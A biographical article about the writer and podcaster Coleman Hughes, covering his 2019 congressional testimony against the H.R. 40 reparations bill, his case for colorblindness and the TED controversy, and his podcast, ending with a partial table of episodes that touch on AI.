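# Coleman Hughes: writer, commentator and host of Conversations with Coleman

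## Education, early essays and the 2019 testimony to Congress

Coleman Hughes, born in New Jersey in 1996, is an American writer and podcast host who argues for what he calls colorblindness. He accepts that everyone notices race, but argues that people should deliberately disregard it when deciding how to treat someone or whom a policy should help. He gave a TED talk on the idea in 2023 and published a book about it, *The End of Race Politics*, in 2024.

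Hughes trained in music and philosophy, and he entered the public debate about artificial intelligence through his interview podcast, *Conversations with Coleman*. In July 2023 he hosted three guests who disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity: the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that it will. By then Hughes had been writing about race for more than five years and was known for that work.

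### Education and posts

Hughes was named a US Presidential Scholar, an honor for high-school seniors, in 2014, and then studied jazz trombone at the Juilliard School in New York. According to Spodek's short biography, *Coleman Hughes*, he soon dropped out to work as an independent jazz and hip-hop artist, and shortly afterwards became interested in applied ethics and public policy at Columbia University. He received a BA in philosophy from Columbia in 2020.

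Hughes began publishing as an undergraduate. *H.R. 40 and the Path to Restorative Justice* (2021) is the House Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing at which he testified in June 2019. In it, the chairman introduces him as a Columbia philosophy student and a columnist for Quillette, an online opinion magazine, who had worked as a freelance opinion writer since January 2018. That date is consistent with his first piece for the blog of Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes a wider range of opinion in universities, which appeared on January 29 of that year. Heterodox Academy's author page, *Coleman Hughes*, still describes him as an undergraduate and lists three outlets, two of them called the Spectator. Within eighteen months he had also written for the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, National Review and City Journal. His Wall Street Journal article of January 2019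 presented Martin Luther King as a "colorblind radical". A New York Times piece the next month, made with Taige Jensen, was about Bayard Rustin, the organizer of the 1963 March on Washington, and his opposition to affirmative action.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and individual responsibility, made Hughes a fellow and a contributing editor of its magazine, City Journal, on May 15, 2020. He had testified to Congress eleven months earlier, so he did not speak as a representative of the institute, although City Journal had already published his work. The institute's announcement also described him as a supporter of the 1776 Project, a response to the New York Times's 1619 Project on the legacy of slavery. The institute's profile, *Coleman Hughes*, describes him as "formerly" a fellow and contributing editor but gives no date for the change.

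By November 2023 he was writing for The Free Press, the news and opinion site that Bari Weiss founded. His author page there, *Coleman Hughes*, describes him as a columnist on race, public policy and applied ethics. He still had the column when he spoke at Bowdoin College in Maine on March 31, 2026, an event covered in The Bowdoin Orient's *Writer and podcaster Coleman Hughes offers a rebuttal of race consciousness* (2026). By then he had a second job under Weiss, who had become editor-in-chief of CBS News. CBS News named 19 new contributors in January 2026, and TV Insider's *CBS News* lists Hughes among them. Axios' *Bari Weiss adds new podcasters and writers as CBS contributors* (2026) presents the hires as a bet on independent voices with their own followings.

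He is also a visiting professor at the University of Austin, a private university in Texas, and still held that post in November 2026. Lonsdale said in *Ep 156* of his podcast that Hughes's course there, "The Legacy of Slavery", covers whether slavery built America's national wealth and whether past injustice explains today's disparities. As of late 2026, Hughes also has a column, a network contract and his own podcast. An undated Clark University event notice lists him as a CNN contributor, but this is probably out of date because he now works for a rival network.

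### The wealth-gap essay

"Black American Culture and the Racial Wealth Gap" was the early Quillette essay that people in Washington noticed. Its most quoted numbers are the median wealth of Black households in Boston, which was $8 for those of American ancestry and $12,000 for those of Caribbean ancestry. An employer or bank clerk who discriminates by skin color would presumably treat both groups alike, so Hughes took the difference as a sign that something other than present-day racism was involved.

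Mike Johnson, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked Hughes about the essay at the 2019 hearing, and Hughes explained his larger point. He said that groups differ in history, culture, location and age, so they should be expected to differ in wealth and income even in a fair society. The average Black American, he noted, is ten years younger than the average White American. He also cited 2015 census figures showing a gap of 21 cents on the dollar in household income between White Americans of Russian and French descent, which he said nobody attributes to discrimination.

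This is a sound warning against inferring discrimination directly from a statistic, but it leaves open what caused the gap between Black and White Americans. Hughes also drew too strong a conclusion from the Boston numbers when he told the committee that differences between Black groups cannot, by definition, come from race or racism. Black families of American ancestry lived through generations of legal segregation in the United States, and most Caribbean immigrants' families did not, so someone who blames American history for the wealth gap would also expect a difference between those two groups. Earlier the same day, Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey had compared the same $8 with roughly $240,000 for White families in Boston and said the gap was the product of policies that had shut Black families out.

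The essays quickly attracted readers. In July 2018 Megan McArdle, in a Washington Post column about race and wealth, described Hughes, then an undergraduate, as "already a thinker to be reckoned with". The following March Nick Gillespie of Reason, a libertarian magazine, called him "one of the most prolific and insightful commentators on race and class" in the country. Both are opinion writers with some sympathy for his side of the argument, so their praise is better evidence of his reach than of the accuracy of his views.

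### H.R. 40 and its witnesses

H.R. 40 is a bill in the US House of Representatives to set up a commission on reparations, meaning payments or other redress for slavery and the legal discrimination that followed it. John Conyers of Michigan first introduced it thirty years before the hearing and reintroduced it in every Congress until he retired, when Sheila Jackson Lee of Texas took it over. The Texas Tribune (2019) explained that the number refers to the 40 acres and a mule that the federal government promised to freed slaves and never delivered. The commission would study slavery, federal and state governments' role in it, later discrimination and the effects that remain, and then recommend remedies. The bill would not itself pay anyone, and Jerrold Nadler, chairman of the full Judiciary Committee, pointed out that it does not specify how the country should make amends. He added that most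 serious proposals so far were for community programs in jobs, health care, housing and education.

The House subcommittee on the Constitution and civil rights met on June 19, 2019. The date was Juneteenth, the anniversary of the day in 1865 when news of emancipation reached Texas. The House had not taken up reparations in more than a decade. Booker, who had sponsored the Senate version, spoke first, followed by eight witnesses. The best known were the actor Danny Glover and Ta-Nehisi Coates, whose 2014 essay in The Atlantic, "The Case for Reparations", had revived the subject. The others included Katrina Browne, a filmmaker descended from the largest slave-trading family in US history; Eugene Taylor Sutton, the Episcopal bishop of Maryland; the economist Julianne Malveaux; and Eric Miller, a law professor who had represented survivors of the 1921 massacre in Tulsa, Oklahoma.

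The other two, Hughes and the retired football player Burgess Owens, opposed the bill but differed in their politics. Owens blamed the Democratic Party for slavery, the Ku Klux Klan and the state of the cities, and proposed that it pay restitution. Hughes told the committee that he had only ever voted for Democrats.

### What Hughes argued

Hughes began by acknowledging that racism was a stain on the country's history and that the failure to pay freed slaves after the Civil War was one of the greatest injustices the US government had ever committed. But he objected that the bill neglected present problems. It mentioned slavery 25 times, incarceration once and homicide not at all, he said, at a time when nearly a million Black Americans were in prison and homicide was the leading cause of death for young Black men. Congress had already apologized for slavery, he added, the House in 2008 and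 the Senate in 2009. He argued that Black people now needed safer neighborhoods, better schools, affordable health care and a less punitive justice system, and that reparations for slavery would deliver none of these.

He then argued that any progress on those problems needs a coalition across racial lines, and that paying reparations would divide the country and make such a coalition harder to build. He said reparations would insult many Black Americans by putting a price on what their ancestors suffered, and would turn the relationship between Black and White citizens into one between plaintiffs and defendants.

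Hughes supported paying reparations to Black Americans who grew up under Jim Crow, the system of segregation laws that lasted into the 1960s, because it had harmed them directly. He named his own grandparents as an example. He opposed reparations based on ancestry, which he called "justice for the dead at the price of justice for the living", and used himself to explain why. He is descended from people enslaved at Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's plantation, but he grew up in a privileged suburban household decades after Jim Crow and attended an Ivy League university. He argued that such a policy would give him federal money but give nothing to a poor worker who had several jobs and no enslaved ancestors.

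Hughes argued that the people to whom the country owed the debt are dead and that their descendants have no right to collect it, anticipating the objection that a debt is owed whatever the creditor's income. He also argued that because reparations by definition go to victims, paying him would make him a victim without his consent, along with the third of Black Americans who tell pollsters they oppose reparations. He concluded that H.R. 40 was a moral and political mistake because what Americans owe one another as citizens does not depend on ancestry and no payment can discharge it.

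The argument about consent is weaker than it sounds, because a person can refuse a check, and a court that compensates a whole class of people does not force an identity on those who never file a claim. The political argument is stronger, but Hughes did not explain why his own proposal would avoid the same problem. Payments to everyone who grew up Black under Jim Crow would also use general taxes to pay people of one race, and might well divide voters in the same way.

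### Where he and Coates disagree

Coates had spoken first, responding to Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader of the Senate, who had said the day before that nobody now alive was responsible for something that happened 150 years ago. Coates replied that a state outlives its citizens. The United States paid pensions to the heirs of Civil War soldiers well into this century, and it honors treaties that are two hundred years old. The injury also continued after 1865, through convict leasing, debt peonage, poll taxes and redlining, the practice of marking Black neighborhoods on maps as bad risks, which kept residents from getting federally backed mortgages. In Chicago, the city he had studied most closely, Black families who could not get ordinary loans bought homes from contract sellers, who kept the deed but left the buyers responsible for taxes and upkeep. He told the committee more than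 once that many of those buyers were still alive.

Hughes and Coates agree about living victims. Hughes's grandparents and Coates's Chicago homeowners belong to roughly the same generation and have the same kind of claim. Miller's evidence shows how hard such a claim is to press. Oklahoma set up a commission much like the one in H.R. 40 to study the Tulsa massacre, in which White residents burned down 35 blocks of a thriving Black district. The commission estimated the damage and recommended payments to survivors and descendants, but the state refused. More than 125 survivors then sued and lost because the law had given them two years from the injury to file. They were direct victims, the group Hughes wanted to compensate, and it took an official inquiry to document their case. The H.R. 40 commission would have covered Jim Crow as well as slavery, so it could have recommended the payments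 Hughes favored. He did not explain why he still opposed it.

Hughes and Coates disagree about what is owed to the descendants of slaves. Coates's examples of pensions and treaties show that the government that owes the debt still exists, which Hughes never denied. Hughes argued that the people it was owed to are dead. The pension example only partly answers him, because soldiers' widows and children collected under laws that named them, and no law names the great-great-grandchildren of slaves. Congress could pass such a law, but whether it should is a moral question about what people inherit, which neither man had time to argue fully.

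Hughes and Coates also disagreed about the causes of today's disparities. Hughes said that slavery and Jim Crow were clearly a factor, but that blaming them for everything excuses recent lawmakers. Prisons did not balloon until the 1980s, he said, and Black and White youth unemployment were nearly identical until the late 1950s. Coates regards slavery, Jim Crow and mass incarceration as one continuous story, linked by a belief in Black inferiority that outlived each set of laws. He said a Black family on $100,000 a year typically lives in the kind of neighborhood where a White family on $35,000 lives. He also responded to the Boston comparison, saying that immigrants who come for opportunity tend to do better than the people already there, whatever their race, but that by the second and third generation the descendants of Caribbean immigrants look statistically like other Black Americans.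 He cited no study for this at the hearing, but if he is right about the later generations, the Boston comparison is much weaker evidence for the argument in Hughes's essay.

The sharpest exchange was over whether Americans know their own history. Several supporters of the bill had said they do not. Hughes answered that scholars have studied American slavery more than any other slavery in the world. Coates agreed, but said Americans had not absorbed the scholarship, or there would be no statues of Confederate leaders in the Capitol. Hughes then cited a Washington Post poll in which 30 percent of Black Virginians wanted Confederate statues to remain. He said he would be happy to see the statues go, but that those people were not ignorant of what had happened to their families. Knowing what the country did does not settle what it should do now. This was his best moment of the day, but the point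 is an odd reason to vote against a study, because the commission's job was to consider both questions.

Much of the disagreement was about what "reparations" meant. Hughes spoke as though it meant federal money for every descendant of slaves. The chairman, Steve Cohen of Tennessee, raised this objection with Bishop Sutton, who said he was not looking for a check. Sutton's diocese, which was more than 90 percent White, had voted unanimously for reparations. He thought this was because its leaders had distinguished reparations from individual payments and talked about funding programs. These included programs on mass incarceration, one of the present problems Hughes accused the bill of neglecting. Coates, however, refused to rule out checks and said that some people deserve them, so Hughes was objecting to an idea that had some support.

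### The reaction

Hughes testified at times over boos, according to WHYY's *‘Why not now?’ for slavery reparations, House panel is told*. The official transcript does not record the booing. It goes straight from Hughes's closing thanks to the chairman, Cohen, saying "Chill, chill, chill, chill." Cohen added that Hughes "was presumptive, but he still has a right to speak", presumably meaning presumptuous, and a moment later asked the room to treat every witness with respect. Mediaite's *‘Chill, Chill, Chill, Chill!’* reported that Cohen banged his gavel as the audience booed. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, reported that people objected aloud several times during the speech and that some laughed and mocked Hughes afterward. One man walked out and called the testimony garbage, according to a CBS report relayed by Townhall (2019), another conservative outlet.

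Comparing the transcript with *My Testimony on Reparations*, the version Hughes published in Quillette, gives some support to the claim about interruptions. In the transcript, he says "Nearly everyone close to me" twice in a row and soon after repeats "I understand that". Neither repetition is in the published version, and speakers often restart a sentence when a room gets noisy. Others also met resistance. Johnson had to ask the audience to let him finish during his opening statement, and someone later shouted "You lie" at another Republican, after which Cohen threatened to have the next person who screamed removed.

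Some critics questioned whether he was qualified to testify. A New York Times opinion writer said that he had "no apparent qualifications other than being black", as The College Fix reported in *‘No apparent qualifications other than being black’*. It was fair to question his expertise, since he was 23 and had no degree yet, and Malveaux and Miller had far more expertise. But he had written about the subject, and three months earlier he had responded in Quillette to Coates's essay, as The Daily Signal noted. Committees also call witnesses for reasons other than scholarship. Glover, for example, was there as an actor and activist.

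Hughes's defenders were mostly on the right. Camp, in the Daily Wire's *MUST-WATCH*, called the testimony "stunning and cogent", and Sahil Handa defended Hughes in National Review two days after the hearing. The Daily Signal's *Young Democrat Booed for Opposing Slavery Reparations at House Hearing* called him a Democrat, though he had told the committee how he voted, not which party he belonged to. Hughes had predicted some of this in his testimony. He said friends had warned him that half the country would take him for a Republican and hate him for it, and that the other half would be angry that he kept his distance from Republicans. He voted for Joe Biden in 2020, but the headline of a 2024 New York Times profile called him a "young Black conservative".

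The Guardian took the arguments more seriously than most and ran Coates's and Hughes's statements together on the day of the hearing. In February 2020 Hughes debated reparations again, with Malveaux, on the podcast *Munk Debates*.

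## The case for colorblindness in his TED talk and book

Hughes was defending colorblindness by name well before TED invited him to speak. In the Hannah Arendt Center's 2020 online talk *In Defense of Color-blindness*, he contrasted colorblindness with race-consciousness and argued that ethics and public policy should both be race-neutral. His TED talk and his book *The End of Race Politics* brought the argument to a much larger audience.

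### The argument of the book

Hughes writes in the book that the aim of colorblindness is "to consciously disregard race", both in dealing with individuals and in making public policy. In the TED talk, which Jesse Singal quotes at length in *Is There "An Extensive Body Of Rigorous Research"* (2023), Hughes compares the word "colorblindness" to "warmhearted", which describes kindness, not temperature. He says people on his own side cause some of the confusion by saying "I don't see color", since they do see it. He wants them to say instead that they try to treat people without regard to race. On WBUR's *Can 'colorblindness' lead to equality in America?* (2024), he called applying this principle to personal life the less controversial half of his view and applying it to policy the more controversial half.

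Hughes argues that colorblindness was a principle of the civil rights movement and of the abolitionists before it. In Open to Debate's *Does Color Blindness Perpetuate Racism?* (2023), the debate that followed his TED talk, he cited the abolitionist Wendell Phillips, who in 1865 wanted a "color blind" government. He also cited Thurgood Marshall and the NAACP, who quoted a Supreme Court dissent calling the Constitution colorblind when they fought segregation in court. He relies most on Martin Luther King, who in *Why We Can't Wait* proposed a Bill of Rights for the Disadvantaged that would help both poor White and poor Black people.

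Margaret Hoover, the host of PBS's *Firing Line*, told Hughes in April 2024 that King's daughter and the director of a King research institute both believed King would have supported some race-based policies. Hughes replied that King's view was not debatable, because King had written it down. The question is more debatable than Hughes suggested. By Hughes's summary, King thought the country had to do something special for Black Americans because it had harmed them in particular. King's written proposal was a program for all the poor, but it doesn't follow that he would have opposed every other approach.

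Hughes also argues that much of today's anti-racism repeats the racial thinking it is meant to end. He calls two of its best-known authors, Robin DiAngelo and Ibram X. Kendi, "neoracists". He takes his definition of racism from King's last book, which describes it as the doctrine that a people is inferior from birth. He applies this definition to DiAngelo's remark that she strives to be "less white", by which she means less ignorant. The remark equates a race with a fault, but it doesn't fit King's definition, because striving to be "less white" only makes sense if "whiteness" is learned rather than inborn.

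His argument against Kendi is stronger. He quotes Kendi as saying, "When I see disparities, I see racism." Hughes borrows his answer from the economist Thomas Sowell and compares disparities to tumors, most of which are benign. About 70 percent of NBA players are Black, compared with 13 percent of the population, and nobody suspects the league of discriminating in their favor. On this view, researchers should look for discrimination before anyone assumes it.

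Hoover read Hughes an objection from Kendi, who argues that a society that stops identifying people by race can no longer see racial inequality. Hughes responded by attacking Kendi's definition of racism. A better answer would have been that a government can record race to detect discrimination without using it to decide who gets a job, and that Hughes's own method of sorting harmful disparities from harmless ones needs data on race.

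### Replacing race with need

A colorblind policy would change who gets help in college admissions. Of three applicants with equal grades, one might be Black and have grown up as Hughes did, in a safe suburb with two attentive parents. Another might be White and have moved between foster homes in a violent neighborhood. The third might be Black and come from a middle-income family in a poor part of a city. A racial preference would help both Black applicants, while a preference based only on family income would probably help only the White one.

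Hughes suggested an "adversity score", which would also count conditions in the applicant's census tract, a small area for which the government publishes statistics. The score would help the foster child a great deal, the city applicant somewhat and the suburban applicant not at all. Hughes was answering his opponent in the debate, the New York Times columnist Jamelle Bouie, who had pointed out that middle-class Black families live in much poorer neighborhoods than middle-class White families. Hughes said that if neighborhood is what matters, the college has the applicant's address and doesn't need race as a stand-in. This is a good answer to Bouie's point about neighborhoods.

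The score would miss any discrimination that the suburban applicant faces because he is Black. Monica Williams, a clinical psychologist, raised this problem in the debate. Hughes replied that race-conscious policies also cause distress, for example to Asian students who hide their chess club membership from admissions officers. He also said that parents should teach children to judge people by character. He could have added that a law against discrimination protects the wealthy applicant without giving him a preference.

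Hughes told Hoover that research suggests Harvard would enroll far fewer Black and Hispanic students if it stopped considering race in admissions and changed nothing else. He has no objection to rules that raise diversity as a side effect, such as admitting the top tenth of students from every high school in a state. That concession makes the principle less clear, because a college might choose such a rule for its racial results and so take race into account even if it ignored race when reading applications.

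Hughes argues that class identifies disadvantage more accurately than race does and that class-based policy provokes less backlash, but he doesn't promise that it would end poverty. Singal thinks he is broadly right about public opinion, since need-based student aid and tax credits for low earners are popular and race-based affirmative action is not. Hughes also cites the sociologist Thomas Espenshade's estimate that affirmative action affects about 1 percent of Black and Hispanic 18-year-olds in a given year. He uses the figure to show how little the policy does for the poor, but a colorblind replacement at the same colleges would be limited in the same way.

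His other example in the talk was the speed camera, which, unlike a police officer, can't detect a driver's race. Singal points out, however, that somebody decides where to put the cameras, and a city that puts most of them in Black neighborhoods will ticket more Black drivers.

### The dispute with TED

Hughes gave the talk in Vancouver in April 2023 and published his complaint, *Why Is TED Scared of Color Blindness?*, in The Free Press that September. A sympathetic post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *TED stiffs Coleman Hughes for conveying a message ideologically unpalatable* (2023), reprinted much of the article. By his account, most of the audience liked the talk. The next day Chris Anderson, the head of TED, told him that Black@TED, a group for Black employees, was upset, and asked whether he would speak with its members. Hughes agreed, but Anderson then said the group was unwilling.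 At a town hall on the last day of the conference, the first two speakers denounced the talk. One called it racist and dangerous, and the other said Hughes was willing to slide back to "separate but equal", the legal doctrine behind segregation. Anderson thanked them and reminded the audience that TED couldn't shy away from controversy.

Two weeks later Anderson emailed Hughes that some people at TED didn't want to post the talk. He said the most challenging objection came from a well-known social scientist, who turned out to be Adam Grant, an organizational psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Grant had told Anderson that rigorous research "directly contradicted" the case for colorblindness. In a published reply, excerpted in HotAir's *TED responds* (2023), Grant said that TED had asked him in early May for a confidential assessment. He said that his concern was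 the evidence and that Hughes appeared never to have received his full commentary.

In *Organizational Leaders Like Chris Anderson Should Stop Indulging Their Most Hysterical Employees*, Singal describes the negotiations that followed. TED first proposed a single video containing the talk and a moderated debate, but Hughes refused. It then proposed two videos released at the same time. Anderson said this would bring the ideas more attention, while Hughes thought it was meant to placate the staff. They finally agreed that TED would release and promote the talk like any other and a debate would follow at least two weeks later.

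TED posted the talk on July 28 and the debate with Bouie two weeks later. On August 17 Hughes compared view counts on TED's website. His talk had 73,000 views. The previous two talks had 569,000 and 787,000, and the next three had between 460,000 and 489,000. He concluded that TED was deliberately failing to promote him, and said that it had put the talk on YouTube only after he emailed to ask about it.

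Anderson replied in The Free Press that many in the audience had welcomed the talk with enthusiasm, but many others had heard it as dangerous. Why Evolution Is True's *Jesse Singal on Coleman Hughes vs. TED* (2023) quotes the passage. A reader's comment at The Free Press quotes his explanation of the numbers. He said that TED had shared the other talks on its podcast, TED Talks Daily, but not Hughes's. The podcast gives a talk a large boost, but a separate team chose the episodes, he said, and many talks never appear there. When he introduced the debate, he had defended it by saying that a short talk can make an idea look finished when most ideas need testing.

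Anderson's explanation accounts for much of the gap, but he also conceded a good part of the complaint. TED had agreed to promote the talk as it would any other, yet the talks around it got a boost that it didn't. This doesn't prove that anyone held it back on purpose. TED Talks Daily eventually carried it, as *A case for color blindness* (2023), on November 16, about seven weeks after Hughes complained in public. The debate requirement is harder for TED to explain. Tim Urban, a blogger and popular TED speaker, said that TED had made no other speaker on race debate as a condition of release.

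Several of Hughes's defenders knew him. Singal calls him a buddy. *Shut Up, the TED Talk People Explained*, which accused TED of burying the talk, is a column on the site of the Manhattan Institute, Hughes's former employer.

### What the research found

Grant's evidence was *On Melting Pots and Salad Bowls* (Leslie, Bono and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis, or study that pools the results of earlier ones. It combined 296 statistical results from 167 separate samples, reported in 114 articles. In his email to Anderson, Grant wrongly described the 296 results as 296 studies.

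The researchers compared four beliefs about how to handle differences between groups. Colorblindness meant ignoring the differences, or stressing what people share or what makes each person unique. Meritocracy meant treating groups equitably, assimilation meant expecting minorities to adopt the majority's ways, and multiculturalism meant learning about, maintaining or valuing differences. The researchers then measured how closely each belief was related to prejudice (negative feelings toward other groups), stereotyping (assumptions about their traits), discrimination (negative treatment of them) and support for policies, such as affirmative action, that give disadvantaged groups extra resources.

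The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. In the first three rows, a negative number means less bias.

| | Colorblindness | Meritocracy | Assimilation | Multiculturalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | −.07 | −.15* | .34 | −.32 |
| Stereotyping | −.19 | .00* | .17 | −.17 |
| Discrimination | −.08* | −.48 | .40 | −.22 |
| Support for diversity policies | −.25 | −.45 | −.38 | .57 |

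*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Colorblindness was associated with less stereotyping and very slightly less prejudice. Its correlation with prejudice was −.07, which accounts for about half of 1 percent of the variation in prejudice, compared with about 10 percent for multiculturalism. The stereotyping figure for colorblindness comes from only 823 people. A second meta-analysis, *The Relationships of Intergroup Ideologies to Ethnic Prejudice*, covered members of majority groups and also linked both beliefs to less prejudice, multiculturalism more strongly.

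Grant fairly pointed out in his published reply that multiculturalism had the better record overall and that colorblindness wasn't reliably linked to less discrimination. Parts of the reply appear in a hostile post by Karlyn, *Adam Grant used research curated by leftist professors to argue against colorblindness*. But the paper doesn't directly contradict Hughes. On average, colorblindness wasn't associated with more bias of any kind. Grant had also told Anderson that colorblind approaches "sometimes backfire", but in this paper that is true of assimilation, which Hughes wasn't defending. Colorblindness was associated with less support for diversity policies, but counting that as a harm assumes that Hughes is wrong about those policies, which is the point in dispute.

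Hughes said that the paper largely supported his talk, which was also too strong. He quoted its findings on prejudice, stereotyping and meritocracy accurately, but the effect on prejudice is close to zero, and multiculturalism did better on that measure. His best evidence is the figure for meritocracy and discrimination. His principle concerns how to treat people, so it arguably has more in common with what the researchers call meritocracy than with what they call colorblindness. But that figure is shaky. Singal found that one large study behind it asked members of the US military whether their leaders made honest efforts to stop racial harassment. Those who said yes reported less harassment, which is little evidence about the effects of believing in merit. Leslie and colleagues say that leaving out measures of discrimination against the respondents themselves didn't alter their conclusions.

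More than three quarters of the studies were correlational, so they can't show that a belief caused anything. In a 1991 Canadian survey, for example, people who favored multiculturalism were also more tolerant, but Singal points out that political outlook could explain both. The meta-analysis also didn't test whether policy should be based on race or class, which was half of Hughes's talk. One sample question for multiculturalism is whether ethnic minorities in the Netherlands should get help to preserve their heritage. Someone could say yes and still want colleges to ignore race.

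### The debate with Jamelle Bouie

Bouie argued that colorblind policy perpetuates racism, though he agreed that people should be colorblind with one another and that a colorblind society is the goal. In his view, race is itself a product of racism, an idea that emerged in the 16th and 17th centuries to justify the enslavement of Africans and the subordination of Indigenous Americans. It left behind segregation, concentrated poverty, exclusion from work and early death, which tend to affect the same groups. He argued that a government can't undo that inequality while ignoring the relationships that produced it. He compared it to class inequality, which Congress addressed in the 1930s both by creating Social Security and by passing a labor relations law that changed the balance of power between workers and employers. Bouie wanted universal and race-conscious programs together.

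Hughes called this a straw man, because he accepts that race is a social reality and disputes only what the government should do about it. The political scientist Candis Watts Smith asked how anyone would know that the country was ready to stop considering race. Hughes answered that colorblindness is a way of fighting racism that makes sense however much racism there is. He also argued that racial categories are too crude. Nigerian Americans earn much more than Black Americans descended from slaves, yet a race-based policy treats them alike.

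Bouie largely accepted that criticism of affirmative action, and blamed the Supreme Court for letting colleges consider race only for the sake of diversity. He would rather name the people the country harmed, the descendants of the enslaved and those affected by Jim Crow. Hughes brought up the income gap between White Americans of French and Russian descent. Bouie replied that universal programs can address such gaps, and that race-conscious policy is for inequality caused by deliberate decisions to disadvantage a racial group.

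This was Bouie's strongest argument, and Hughes had accepted part of it in 2019, when he supported reparations for Black Americans who grew up under Jim Crow. Segregation laws sorted people by race, so compensating their victims would require sorting people the same way. Hughes could define the recipients by what the law did to them rather than by their race, but Bouie could defend many of his own policies the same way.

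Hughes and Bouie spent much of the debate on history. Bouie said that Phillips had used the phrase "color blind" while attacking Lincoln's plan to readmit Louisiana without changing relations between its White and Black residents. Phillips also wanted votes for Black Americans and land for freed people, which Bouie considered race-conscious. The vote is a poor example of a race-conscious policy, since letting Black men vote on the same terms as White men is colorblind by Hughes's definition. Land for freed people is a better example, although a law could grant it on the basis of past enslavement rather than race.

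The evidence on the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin supports Hughes less clearly. Hughes quoted a 1974 letter in which Rustin said that the movement's leaders had explicitly opposed "reverse discrimination". Bouie answered that in the same decade Rustin chaired the board of a program that placed 18,000 minority workers in building-trade apprenticeships. Hughes said that Rustin favored aggressive outreach followed by selection on merit, a position close to Hughes's own. But outreach aimed at minority workers takes race into account, so Rustin's record supports Hughes's opposition to racial preferences better than his closing demand to "end race in policy altogether".

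### Questions about the book

In *Coleman Hughes on Colorblindness, Jazz, and Identity*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Hughes and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed how far the principle extends, including whether a colorblind society would have created jazz and whether people should also try to be blind to traits such as autism. The jazz question is hard for Hughes, a trombonist who wants race to matter less, because jazz grew out of Black American life under segregation.

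Hoover asked Hughes whether some of the conservatives who had taken up colorblindness had a different agenda. He said that this was always possible, but that the larger change was among liberals, who had once believed in colorblindness and then abandoned it. He wanted the Democratic Party to take it up again. He also criticized people on the right who had called Baltimore's elected Black mayor a "DEI mayor" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) after a bridge collapsed there in 2024. He called the label stupid and "arguably racist". He welcomed companies' retreat from DEI programs, but said he would support a version that sought out a wider range of candidates and then judged them all by the same standard. He was still arguing against race consciousness at Bowdoin College in March 2026.

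## The podcast and its episodes on artificial intelligence

Hughes started his podcast, Conversations with Coleman, in 2019, the year he testified to Congress. The first guest in its archive is the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, who talked with him about reparations. Hughes advertised the show as a place for honest conversations about race, politics and culture, but it covered science almost from the start. The fourth guest was the physicist Sean Carroll. The fifth was Annaka Harris, who wrote a book on consciousness and discussed AI among other subjects.

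### Format, money and the move to The Free Press

By mid-May 2026 Hughes had published 241 episodes, about 270 hours of audio, according to a directory entry for The Free Press' *Conversations with Coleman*. Most last between 57 and 79 minutes and have one guest. He also publishes solo essays, answers to listeners' questions and recordings of events elsewhere, such as his debate with Bouie. The most common topics are race and policing, along with free speech, gender and, since the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel.

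Hughes sometimes debates guests on the show, although according to its blurb it "isn't about debating. It's about discovery." In 2025 he argued with the comedian Dave Smith about Israel and American foreign policy for three and a half hours, and his March 2026 episode with the journalist Glenn Greenwald has the word "debate" in its title.

Hughes has had trouble finding guests who disagree with him about race. In 2021 he said he had sent dozens of invitations to prominent people on the other side and all of them had declined. The only invitation he had made public was a 2020 open letter to Kendi. When listeners complained in 2023 that he had interviewed only defenders of Israel, he asked on Twitter whom to invite and then booked Yousef Munayyer, a Palestinian-American analyst.

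Hughes doesn't limit his guests to experts, and he usually isn't an expert on the topic himself. This caused a problem in 2021, when the environmental writer Michael Shellenberger told him that climate change had not made wildfires in California and Australia more intense. Hughes later told listeners that some of Shellenberger's claims were "very misleading or outright false" and that he should have pushed back. He promised to bring on a mainstream climate scientist, and later that year he interviewed Tim Flannery, a former head of Australia's climate commission. The correction was honest, but it presumably came after most listeners had heard the first interview. An interviewer with no technical training runs the same risk of leaving false claims unchallenged when the subject is AI.

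Before 2025, Hughes raised money from listeners and advertisers. He reserved some solo episodes, the full versions of some interviews and most question sessions for paying members, who joined through his website or Patreon, a service for supporting creators. In 2021 he said that he had given around 400 memberships to people who couldn't afford one, and asked others to donate so that he could continue. His sponsors included a news-comparison app, a job site and a meat delivery company.

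The show peaked at 51 episodes in 2023, then slowed considerably. The last episode Hughes made independently was "Underdog Innovation", with the investor Joe Lonsdale, dated March 27, 2025 in the listing for The Free Press' *Conversations With Coleman*. He relaunched the show with The Free Press that June, with Bari Weiss as his first guest. The show still carries advertising, and The Free Press also uses the feed to promote its other podcasts and live events. The pace has since recovered, with 25 episodes in the first four and a half months of 2026.

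The Webby Awards, which honor online work, nominated the show for best interview or talk show in 2026. Hughes asked listeners for their votes on April 16, the last day of voting. He said he was in second place and couldn't believe he was up against Oprah. The link he gave led to the category for individual episodes, so the nomination was probably for one interview, not the whole series. He didn't announce a win in the episode descriptions of the next seven weeks.

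In September 2026 Hughes was still releasing weekly episodes, mostly on his older subjects. The listing for Conversations with Coleman includes episodes with the economist Roland Fryer on academic courage, Delano Squires on the decline of the Black two-parent family, and Elliot Kaufman on how Israel fought its war after October 7.

### How often AI comes up

Nineteen episodes released up to early June 2026 mention AI in their title or description. The table leaves out trailers and a 2021 interview about China whose only reference to AI is a hashtag.

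| Date | Guest | Subject in connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 or 2020 | Annaka Harris, writer | Consciousness |
| Early 2022 | Rob Reich, political philosopher | Ethics of big technology companies |
| Early 2022 | Andrew Yang, former presidential candidate | Jobs and automation |
| Spring 2022 | Tim Urban, blogger | Not specified |
| Later in 2022 | Will MacAskill, philosopher | Humanity's long-term future |
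| Late 2022 | Rama Chellappa, AI researcher | Deepfakes, art, jobs, discrimination, alignment |
| Early 2023 | Nita Farahany, law professor | Technology that reads brain activity |
| Spring 2023 | David Deutsch, physicist | Advances in AI |
| Spring 2023 | Paul Bloom, psychologist | Language, art, misalignment |
| July 2023 | Yudkowsky, Marcus and Aaronson | Extinction and alignment |
| Mid-2025 | Tim Urban | Not specified |
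| Mid-2025 | Justine Bateman, filmmaker | Art |
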